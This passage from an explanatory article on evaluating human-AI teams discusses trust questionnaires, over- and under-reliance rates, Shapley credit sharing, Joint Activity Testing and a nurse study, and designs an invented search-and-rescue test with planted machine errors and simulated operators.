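| How often she checks the machine's sources or camera feed | A rule may require the check |
| How long she looks at the machine's display | She may look without taking anything in |
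| Heart rate or brain activity | A difficult task can change these whatever she thinks of the machine |

The best way to separate reliance from mere agreement is to record a person's answer before and after they see the machine's. If the medic estimates that a survivor can wait 40 minutes, the drone says 20, and she settles on 30, she has moved halfway towards the drone's answer. If both had said 20 from the start, her final answer wouldn't show how much she relied on the drone. The method doesn't suit urgent work, though, because she has to stop and give an estimate she might not otherwise have made.

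### An experiment on whether trust scores predict reliance

Porter and Fealing compared TOAST scores with real choices. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of bullets and empty casings, either by hand or with an automated tool called Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% of the time for the other half. Some received an explanation of how it worked, and the rest read a text of similar length that didn't explain it.

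Participants first made up to 60 single decisions. They then faced up to 15 blocks of four pictures, and before each block they had to choose whether Helper would sort all four. The penalty for a mistake was between 1 and 100 points, depending on the block. They filled in TOAST before training, after the single decisions and after the blocks.

After the single decisions, trust had fallen among people with the 60% Helper but hadn't changed significantly among people with the 90% Helper. This is encouraging, since a trust score should depend on the machine's quality. But after the blocks, trust fell in both groups, even though neither group's version of Helper had changed. Porter and Fealing suggest that people may have lost trust because they could no longer decide case by case, or because of what they saw Helper do in the blocks. Testers who compare trust scores from two trials with different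 rules could therefore mistake the effect of the rules for a difference between the machines.

The final TOAST scores had almost no correlation with reliance (−0.03). With 294 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.08, which rules out anything but a weak relation. But Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how steeply each person's preference for sorting by hand rose with the penalty, not by how often the person used Helper overall. The penalty also had little effect on most people. The share who sorted by hand stayed between 56% and 69%, even though the largest penalty was 100 times the smallest. The result is good evidence against using TOAST to predict how operators will respond to higher stakes, but it leaves open whether TOAST predicts how much they use a machine in general.

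The real stakes were also low, because participants could earn a bonus of at most one dollar. Another 120 people left before the end, 63% of them from the groups that received the explanation, so the people who stayed in those groups may have been unusually patient. Participants' use of Helper settled after about 15 decisions on average, though for 12% of them it never did. A tester who measures reliance during an operator's first few decisions will therefore mostly measure how the operator gets to know the machine.

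### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Testers can count reliance directly if they know which outputs were right. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts. Under-reliance is the share of right outputs that she rejects. Here is an invented case with 100 outputs:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs | 14 | 6 | 20 |
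| **Total** | **90** | **10** | **100** |

The operator misses most of the errors she is there to catch, even though her 90% acceptance rate is only 10 percentage points above the machine's 80% accuracy. Out of 100 outputs, she accepts 14 of the 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance of 70%, and rejects 4 of the 80 correct ones, an under-reliance of 5%.

An operator's acceptance rate can match the system's accuracy even when the operator relies on the system poorly. If 80 of a system's 100 outputs are right, an operator who accepts 60 of the right outputs and all 20 wrong ones has an acceptance rate of 80%, but an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of 25%. Testers also need to report these last two rates together, because an operator can reduce over-reliance to zero by rejecting everything.

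Rejecting an error helps only if the operator then gets the case right. If she corrects all six errors she rejected but replaces the four right outputs with wrong answers, the pair gets 82 cases right, compared with 80 for the machine alone. If she corrects only three of the six, the pair gets 79.

Over-reliance is usually harder to estimate precisely than under-reliance, because it is measured on the machine's errors and good machines make few. If people accept 14 of 20 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for over-reliance runs from about 48% to 85%. If they reject 4 of 80 correct outputs, the interval for under-reliance runs from about 2% to 12%. If the machine were right 99% of the time, a tester would need about 2,000 outputs to see 20 errors.

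A high rate of over-reliance also doesn't prove that the operator was careless. In the programming experiment with hidden defects, participants missed 43 of 71, an over-reliance rate of 61%. They could have found those defects by reading or running the code, but a medic who sees only the drone's message "no survivors in the north wing" cannot tell whether it is right. Before retraining an operator, testers should check whether she had the information to reject the errors she accepted. They should also calculate both rates for each condition, since an operator may handle errors well in clear air and accept nearly all of them in dust.

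### Dividing the credit between members

Reliance rates measure how the operator uses the machine, but not how much each of them contributed to the team's score. Those contributions are hard to work out when each member affects what the other does. The simplest method is to remove a member and see how the score changes. With one human and one AI, this gives the same figures as augmentation and synergy. In the earlier example, where the human scored 80%, the AI 85% and the team 82%, removing the AI lowers the score by 2 points and removing the human raises it by 3.

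Removing a member to measure their contribution fails when members duplicate each other. Suppose two drones search the same building, and either could find every survivor by itself. Removing one drone doesn't change the score, so neither gets any credit, even though removing both would leave nobody to find the survivors. Removal is also useless for a member the team can't work without. If only the medic can treat patients, removing her reduces the score to zero and gives her all the credit.

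Testers can instead swap a member for a standard substitute, such as the previous model of the robot. This keeps the team working, but the result depends on the substitute, and testers can easily choose a weak one that makes the original member look better. The medic may also know the habits of the robot she has trained with, so its replacement may at first look worse than it is.

Team sports offer a way to use the swaps that happen anyway. In basketball, a player's plus-minus is the number of points the team scores minus the number it concedes while that player is on court. Analysts then compare many line-ups to adjust for teammates and opponents. Applied to rescue teams, the method might start from these invented numbers of survivors saved:

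| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medic A | 9 | 7 |
| Medic B | 6 | 4 |

Medic A saves three more people than medic B with either robot, and either medic saves two more people with robot 1 than with robot 2. But if medic A had worked only with robot 1 and medic B only with robot 2, the tester would see a gap of five and couldn't divide it between medics and robots. Records from ordinary service often have this problem, because crews tend to keep the same equipment. The method also assumes that the medic's and robot's contributions can be added together. If medic B and robot 2 had trained together and saved eight people, no set of fixed values for the medics and robots would fit all four results.

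Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, do take such joint effects into account. The tester imagines the members joining one at a time, notes how much each one adds, and averages over every possible order. In the case with scores of 80, 85 and 82:

- If the human joins first, the human adds 80 points and the AI then adds 2.
- If the AI joins first, the AI adds 85 points and the human then adds −3.

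The human's value is (80 − 3)/2 = 38.5 and the AI's is (85 + 2)/2 = 43.5, which add up to the team's 82 points. But the human gets nearly half the credit even though the AI would do better alone. Shapley values are meant for sharing out a result fairly, and a buyer who uses them to decide whom to keep will sometimes keep the wrong member.

The shares also depend on which score counts as zero. If guessing would get 50% right and the tester credits only the points above that, the human's share falls from 47% to 42%. The method also requires a score for every possible combination of members, which means three scores for a team of two, seven for a team of three and 1,023 for a team of ten. Testers can estimate the shares from a sample of the orders in which members could join, but some smaller teams, such as a robot and a drone without a medic, may be unable to do the job at all.

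None of these methods can pinpoint a bad decision. A low value for the robot could result from a weak motor, a poor map or a medic who never gives it useful work, and testers still need the logs to find out which.

### How far researchers have validated these measures

A measure can be easy to calculate but useless. To validate one, researchers have to show that it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, changes when something relevant has, and predicts an outcome that matters. TOAST detected differences in trust when researchers initially validated it with people connected to the armed forces. In Porter and Fealing's later experiment, it only partly met the second requirement, and it did not predict reliance as they measured it.

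Many other questionnaires have a similar weakness. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) responds to the concern that existing surveys were designed to measure trust between people or trust in automation, so they may miss what is particular to teams that combine people and automation.

The team measures in IDA's framework need validation too. Several of its definitions, including those of intervention and workload transfer, draw on a 2018 catalogue of metrics by Praveen Damacharla and colleagues. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out that this catalogue didn't cover evaluation methods or testbeds, the standard tasks and equipment on which researchers can compare measures. They rated 12 earlier reviews of human-machine teaming and judged that two fully covered metrics but none fully covered testbeds. They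 were arguing for their own, broader review, so they had a reason to be strict. They also cite a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of them done in laboratories, and a measure that works there may fail when operators are tired and the consequences are real.

In its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), the US Department of Defense describes its models and measures for human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". The Department wants evaluations to go beyond questionnaires, and warns that familiar measures such as reaction time and accuracy may not capture how people perform in a complex, changing situation. It also says that current metrics rely on single-use test cases that don't account for people and machines working as partners. This makes it hard to apply lessons from one programme to the next.

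The Department's advice is partly inconsistent with this assessment. The Department tells testers to use standardised, established metrics for situational awareness and role clarity, but says a few pages later that validating the metrics for both, and for trust, will take significant investment. Until these metrics are validated, testers can reasonably use them to find problems, but shouldn't pass or fail a system on them. The guidebook covers military machines that act physically and excludes decision aids that only give advice, so its judgement doesn't extend to chat assistants.

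Testing teams takes a lot of resources because each team counts as one observation. For example, a tester needs about 85 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between role clarity in the first half of a mission and success in the second half. Even in ASIST, a large research programme, one of the agents in the third study had only 13 teams.

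## Designing a test of the whole team

Testers who can test only one or two dozen teams have to choose carefully what each team faces. A sample of ordinary cases would contain few in which the machine's help does harm. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says designers and testers should make sure that a team can cope with off-normal situations as well as ordinary ones. A method from Ohio State University builds the whole test around off-normal situations.

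### Joint Activity Testing

Dane Morey and Michael Rayo work at the university's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory, which has used the method since 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as evaluating people and machines together as the challenge to them increases, so that testers can anticipate how the team will respond to scenarios nobody tried. A test has four steps:

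1. Choose cases that range from easy to very hard.
2. Check that the machine does well in some of them, poorly in others, and misleads its user in a few.
3. Have people work through the cases with the machine and without it.
4. Plot performance against difficulty and look for the point where it collapses.

Testers need to rank the cases by difficulty twice, once for the machine and once for people, because a case that is hard for the machine can be easy for a person. A drone with a heat-sensing camera may miss a survivor under a foil blanket whom a medic would see at once on ordinary video. Testers can get both rankings by having the machine and a few people work through the cases separately before the team test. Cases that are hard only for the machine are especially useful, because they show whether its bad advice makes people give up answers they would have got right on their own.

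Here are invented results for a medic who searches a building with and without a drone:

| Level of dust | Survivors found without drone | Survivors found with drone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear air) | 90% | 98% | +8 |
| 2 | 85% | 97% | +12 |
| 3 | 78% | 94% | +16 |
| 4 | 70% | 75% | +5 |
| 5 | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| **Average** | **76.6%** | **78.8%** | **+2.2** |

The drone helps on average, but at level 5 it halves the number of survivors found, because the medic believes its reports that rooms are empty and stops searching them herself. This is brittleness, a sharp fall in performance when conditions move beyond those the system handles well. The graph should also show the time taken, since a team may stay accurate for a while by working more slowly.

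Ohio State University's licensing page *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* advertises predictions beyond the test conditions, but the table gives a reason for caution. A tester who stopped at level 3 would have seen the drone's advantage grow with every step and might have predicted an even larger one at level 5. Testing at level 4 would have given a warning, but not shown how far performance was about to fall. Extrapolation is safer when the hardest test cases already go beyond what the designers expect in use.

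CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*, a notice about a conference poster, reports that the laboratory had applied the method in four domains by October 2021. Most of these projects had only 20 to 30 participants, so the later study of nurses is by far the strongest evidence for the method.

### How AI predictions affected nurses

David Woods argued in 1985 that person and machine should be judged together. He, Morey and Rayo later tested 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who turned out to be emergencies and low ratings to the others.

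Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants could always see the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added: nothing, a percentage prediction that the patient would need emergency care, annotations that marked relevant data, or both. They built these tools for the study and designed them to resemble ones in current use.

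In an article for AI Frontiers, the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% because the measure is how well participants told emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they gave emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A loss of 100% would reduce it to zero, and a loss of 120% would reduce it to −0.6, meaning that participants were slightly less concerned about the patients in danger than about the others.

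An average would have hidden this. If one prediction in ten is misleading, and we use the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, the average change is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or about +43%. It stays positive until more than a third of the predictions are misleading. Most real predictions would fall between these extremes, so the figures only illustrate how a tool can greatly improve average performance while making some patients less safe than they would be without it.

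Considered separately, the nurses and the algorithm seemed to complement each other, since unaided nurses easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with. But nurses using the algorithm got those cases wrong. Further analysis suggested that they couldn't reliably tell a good prediction from a bad one. The researchers don't attribute the errors to laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

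Adding annotations to explain the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State News that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations alone had similar but smaller effects, both good and bad. A hospital more concerned about rare disasters than average performance might therefore prefer annotations alone. Testers could also try a less prominent bar before anyone abandons the predictions.

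The study had many participants, who produced about 4,600 ratings, but the ratings cover only ten patients. The results at either extreme depend on the few patients whose predictions were best or worst, so ten different patients might give noticeably different percentages. Participants also rated their concern instead of treating anyone, and a nurse on a ward might check a worrying patient whatever the red bar showed. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size because it agrees with earlier research on people who defer to automated advice.

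*Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), from the university's data analytics institute (TDAI), summarises the recommendations as two minimum requirements, which are to test people and AI together and to do so across the full range of AI performance. The AI Frontiers article also warns against simply patching each failure that a test reveals. Every test misses some failures, and a patch can introduce new ones, so evaluators should also test whether professionals can recognise and recover from errors that nobody anticipated.

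The researchers concede that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm and that it takes considerable expertise. They are writing software and a step-by-step guide so that more people can use the method early in development.

### Choosing and preparing the operators

The nurse study had enough participants to make up for many differences between them. A test with 20 operators has too few for that, and Porter and colleagues complain that military testers make little or no effort to control which operators take part at which test points. If the novices work in dust and the veterans in clear air, testers can't tell whether dust or inexperience lowered the score.

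They recommend choosing operators who differ in traits likely to affect teamwork, then testing the different types under conditions as similar as possible. Each type needs several people, because a single novice could do badly for reasons unrelated to being a novice. Testers won't know all the relevant traits in advance. A designer might tell them that the machine responds to how assertive its partner is, and a trial might show that the partner's height matters too. The AI Frontiers article claims that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who benefits from it, so it may be worth checking in a small pilot whether the obvious traits matter before building a large test around them.

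Most of the effort goes into recruitment. Three traits with two levels each make eight types of operator, so testing three people of each type takes 24 operators. The tester has to find people who fit each type rather than use whoever is free that week.

To find out whether a machine reduces workload, Porter and colleagues recommend comparing performance with and without it. Testers need fewer people for this comparison if each operator works both ways. Suppose operators' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the machine adds 5. With separate groups, testers need about 63 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If every operator works both ways and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 15 people in total are enough. But practice carries over from one session to the next, so half the operators should start with the machine and half without it, and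 the testers need two sets of equally difficult scenarios.

Operators also need the long familiarisation period that lets complacency develop. Porter and colleagues don't say how long it should last. A practical rule would be to track how often operators check the machine's camera feed each week, and to begin testing once that figure has stopped falling. This is probably the most demanding choice in the design. It occupies operators for weeks, and developers have to hold back major updates meanwhile, or the operators will arrive at the test with habits learned on an earlier version of the machine. If the machine records its own data, though, this period can supply evidence too.

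Most tests require operators to use the machine. That lets testers complete every planned test point, but it prevents them from observing whether anyone would choose to use it. Porter and colleagues want a mixture of structured runs and free runs, in which use is optional. Free runs give testers less control over the conditions and can make the machine look better than it is. If operators launch a drone only in clear air, where it finds 95% of survivors, its log will show 95% even if it finds only 55% in dust. The success rate from free runs therefore shouldn't replace the rate from structured ones. Free runs are useful because they show whether operators choose to use the drone and let testers collect their reasons when they don't.

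### Recording and graded release

All of these choices depend on good records of the machine's inputs, intermediate conclusions and actions. Porter and colleagues argue that the machine must record these itself, because people can't write down enough detail and two situations that look identical to an observer may differ in ways that change the machine's behaviour.

Early in testing, nobody knows which internal variables matter, so the machine may have to record nearly all of them. Testers can cut the list as they learn. This produces huge amounts of data to move, store and protect. An enemy with access to military records might reconstruct how the machine decides, or alter the records to corrupt its future training. In a large neural network, it's also unclear which internal values are worth recording. The supplier may refuse to share the data if the buyer hasn't secured the rights to it,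 so Porter and colleagues want both the recorder and the rights in place from the start of a programme.

Porter and colleagues suggest using the same equipment in reverse, to feed the machine artificial inputs, so that testers can plant failures without damaging anything. They also suggest changing the labels that one part of the machine passes to another, so that a machine that recognises a mannequin can treat it as a living person.

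Some functions are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate convincingly. For these, Porter and colleagues extend their comparison with junior doctors into a procedure called graded autonomy with limited capability fielding. Applied to the rescue robot, it might run as follows:

1. The robot carries only supplies. For each survivor it encounters, it records whether and how it would have lifted them, while people do the lifting.
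2. Experts review these "shadow" decisions. If the decisions are good enough, the robot may lift people whose rescue the medic approves one by one.
3. If that goes well, the robot lifts people while the medic watches and can stop it.
4. The medic gives the order and turns to other work.

Each stage applies to a finished function, and the service gets a useful supply carrier without waiting for its other functions. The procedure has drawbacks besides the extra years it takes. A shadow decision has no consequences, so experts can see that the robot would have lifted a trapped man by the shoulders, but not whether the slab above him would have moved or how a medic would have reacted. The middle stages rely on supervision and share its weaknesses, and a software change to an approved function can force testers to repeat earlier stages. For a robot that only carries supplies, ordinary testing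 would be cheaper and just as good.

### The STAR-SKY flight simulator

In *STAR-SKY*, researchers can change who controls an aircraft during a mission and measure the effects on the pilot. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the defence company Thales, the research centre of the French air force academy and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

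The participant flies a simulated Rafale fighter in a fictional war. Written orders specify the ground targets, a refuelling after the second strike, and areas to avoid because of cities, missiles or a neutral neighbour. The participant must also answer the radio and use information from a drone. Before the recorded flights, the participant flies freely for ten minutes and practises the mission for another ten. Sensors then track heart rate, breathing and activity at the front of the brain. After every flight, the participant fills in questionnaires on workload, awareness of the situation and stress.

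The pilot study compared three conditions. In the reference condition, participants flew without help. In the manual condition, they could switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading. In the dynamic condition, an AI recommended that it take over, and participants could accept or refuse. The simulator also has an automatic mode in which the AI takes control by itself, but the pilot study reports no data for it.

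| Average per flight | Reference | Manual | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues' data are much too limited to support their conclusion that more autonomy improved performance and reduced mental load. The paper doesn't give the number of participants or any significance tests. Its averages would all fit eight flights in each condition, which would mean four participants who flew each condition twice. If each flight had three targets, the missed strikes would be 8, 3 and 2 out of 24, and the AI would have missed only one fewer strike than the autopilot.

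The order of the flights is a bigger problem. The paper lists them as reference, manual, dynamic, then the same again. If everyone flew in that order, each dynamic flight came one place after a manual flight and two places after a reference flight. An improvement of 7.5 points per flight from practice alone would then account for the whole difference between dynamic and manual, and for 15 of the 24 points between dynamic and reference. Starting different participants at different points in the sequence would have removed this problem with almost no extra work.

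The AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, which the autopilot apparently couldn't, so the comparison mixes the effect of a recommendation with the effect of a more capable machine. STAR-SKY is still a promising testbed because it puts realistic demands on a pilot while control shifts between pilot and machine. Its designers propose measuring the share of takeovers next. They could also include some bad AI recommendations and see whether pilots refuse them.

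### A test for the search-and-rescue team

Suppose a rescue service wants to know whether a medic should work with the drone and robot from the collapsed-building example or with the present crew and equipment. Its testers can set up a training site with actors who call for help and dummies for the robot to lift. The following design is invented, but its arithmetic shows what such a test involves.

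| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Dust | None, light, thick |
| Casualties | 4 or 12 |
| Radio link | Good or weak |
| Medic's disaster experience | Under or over two years |
| Medic's experience with robots | Some or none |

The first three factors make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions. The last two make four types of medic, and the testers recruit six of each, 24 in all. Each medic works through all 12 conditions once, six with the machines and six without. The testers pair medics of the same type, so that in each condition one has the machines and the other does not. They vary the order of conditions between pairs and change the layout of the rubble between a medic's runs. The test takes 288 runs.

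Before the test, every medic does routine exercises with the drone and robot in two three-hour sessions a week for six weeks. That is 36 hours each and 864 hours in total. If a formal run takes an hour, this familiarisation takes three times as many medic-hours as the test.

**Planted failures.** Each medic has six runs with the machines and receives one false message in two of them, for a total of 48 across all medics. Half of these messages report that a wing is empty when the camera feed shows a survivor's hand. The other half rank a sprained wrist above a crushed leg, although the video shows both injuries. A medic who checks the video can catch every error. If a run contains about 40 machine messages, fewer than one in a hundred is false, which is rare enough for medics to become complacent.

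**Forced handovers.** In three of the six runs, the robot stops while carrying a dummy and returns control to the medic, at least five minutes before or after any planted error. Half of these 72 handovers come while she has both hands on a patient. The testers record when she notices, whether she knows she now controls the robot, and how long she takes to bring the dummy to safety. They analyse each medic's first handover separately because people react more slowly when they don't expect a handover.

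**Free missions.** After the formal runs, each medic does two missions in which she may leave either machine in the truck.

The testers write down the pass criterion before the first run. The team with machines has to meet all three parts:

- At each level of dust, the testers can be confident that the share of survivors treated in time is no more than 5 percentage points lower than without the machines.
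- The medics catch at least 40 of the 48 planted errors.
- In none of the 72 handovers does the robot hold a dummy while nobody is controlling it.

Each level of dust has 48 matched comparisons. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 points either way, and somewhat wider in practice because the same medics appear in more than one comparison. Catching 40 of 48 errors gives 95% confidence that medics catch more than 70% of such errors, if we ignore that each medic contributes two of the 48 results. A team whose true catch rate is 90% would pass this part about 95% of the time, and a team whose rate is 80% would pass about 36% of the time. Even a perfect record in the handovers shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 4%, so the service should not let the robot carry real people until it has more evidence.

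Suppose the machines raise the share of survivors treated in time by 9 points in clear air and 6 in light dust, but lower it by 12 in thick dust. The average is a gain of 1 point, and the team fails the test. The service could still buy the machines for clear air and light dust, but medics would then have to recognise when the dust is too thick and stop using them, and the testers would have to check that medics do this in the middle of a rescue. If most medics leave the robot in the truck during the free missions, the service should find out why before it buys anything.

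### Replacing the operators with software

A test like this is so expensive that developers often use artificial operators instead of people. Micah Carroll and colleagues published an influential early example in 2019, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soups. They trained a model on recordings of people playing together to imitate a human player's next move. They then trained one set of agents to play with this model and another to play with copies of themselves.

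The agents that had practised with copies did very well with those copies but much worse with a humanlike partner, because they had learned to expect a partner who played exactly as they did. Agents trained with the human model scored better overall with real people. Carroll and colleagues tested the agents against a second human model, built from different recordings. Testers need the same separation, because testing a machine with the artificial operator it was trained with will make it look better than it is.

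The model had learned how people play a short, busy cooking game. It could still be a poor imitation of a supervisor, because it could not reproduce the complacency that a person may develop after six uneventful weeks.

Tests of AI agents now use language models as simulated customers. In *τ²-bench* (Barres and colleagues, 2025), an agent helps a customer whose phone has lost its connection. Only the customer can change the phone's settings, so the agent has to explain what to do and find out what happened. This makes it a limited test of a team with divided authority. The agents did considerably worse when they had to guide the customer than when they could operate the phone themselves. The simulated customers also made mistakes, which Barres and colleagues reduced by tying what the customers could report and do to the actual state of the phone.

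Two studies from 2026 compared simulated customers with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Preethi Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do shopping tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

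*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too much alike, and showed less frustration and vagueness than real customers. This generally made the agents look more successful than they were with people. More capable language models didn't necessarily simulate customers more realistically.

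A tester can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the error varies in size, and sometimes in direction, from task to task, much as it varied between scenarios in the medical study with simulated patients.

Rule-based operators have a different weakness, because their rules may not match how people behave. In the minefield simulation by Singh and Szajnfarber, some mixed teams did better than both the human alone and the AI alone, and others did worse than both, so testing only those two wouldn't have shown the range of team results. But one of the simulated humans grows more suspicious with each consecutive report of a clear road, until a mine or a doubtful road resets its suspicion. Experiments on complacency suggest that many real supervisors become less watchful during such a run, so a simulation with this rule would make long quiet periods look safer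 than they are.

Porter and colleagues argue that building a simulation that makes the same decisions as a person would amount to solving the problem of building AI, so for now real people have to take part. Many tests don't need such a realistic simulation. A program that sends three orders at once is enough to check whether they crash a robot's software. But testing whether medics catch a false report requires a simulated operator that overlooks things as medics do, and nobody has shown that one exists.

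The rescue service could build an artificial medic from half of the real medics' runs and check whether it predicts the results of the other half in each condition, including which planted errors the medics missed. If the predictions are good, the testers can use the artificial medic to search hundreds of other conditions for problems, then test the worst ones with real medics. They should repeat the check after any major change to the drone or robot, because the recordings show how medics behaved with the old version.

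### What the US defence guidebooks leave open

The US Department of Defense published guidebooks on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and of autonomous systems in September 2025. The September guidebook gives useful advice on measuring teams, but that advice covers only part of a test's design.

The tester still has to make most of the decisions in the rescue design. General guidance can't specify how many medics to recruit, which of their traits matter, how many weeks of routine work they need, or how many planted errors they may miss. A programme could therefore use every recommended measure with a handful of fresh volunteers in easy conditions and learn very little about the team it will field. Buyers can guard against this by asking to see the test plan before the results and checking whether it includes cases where the machine is wrong.
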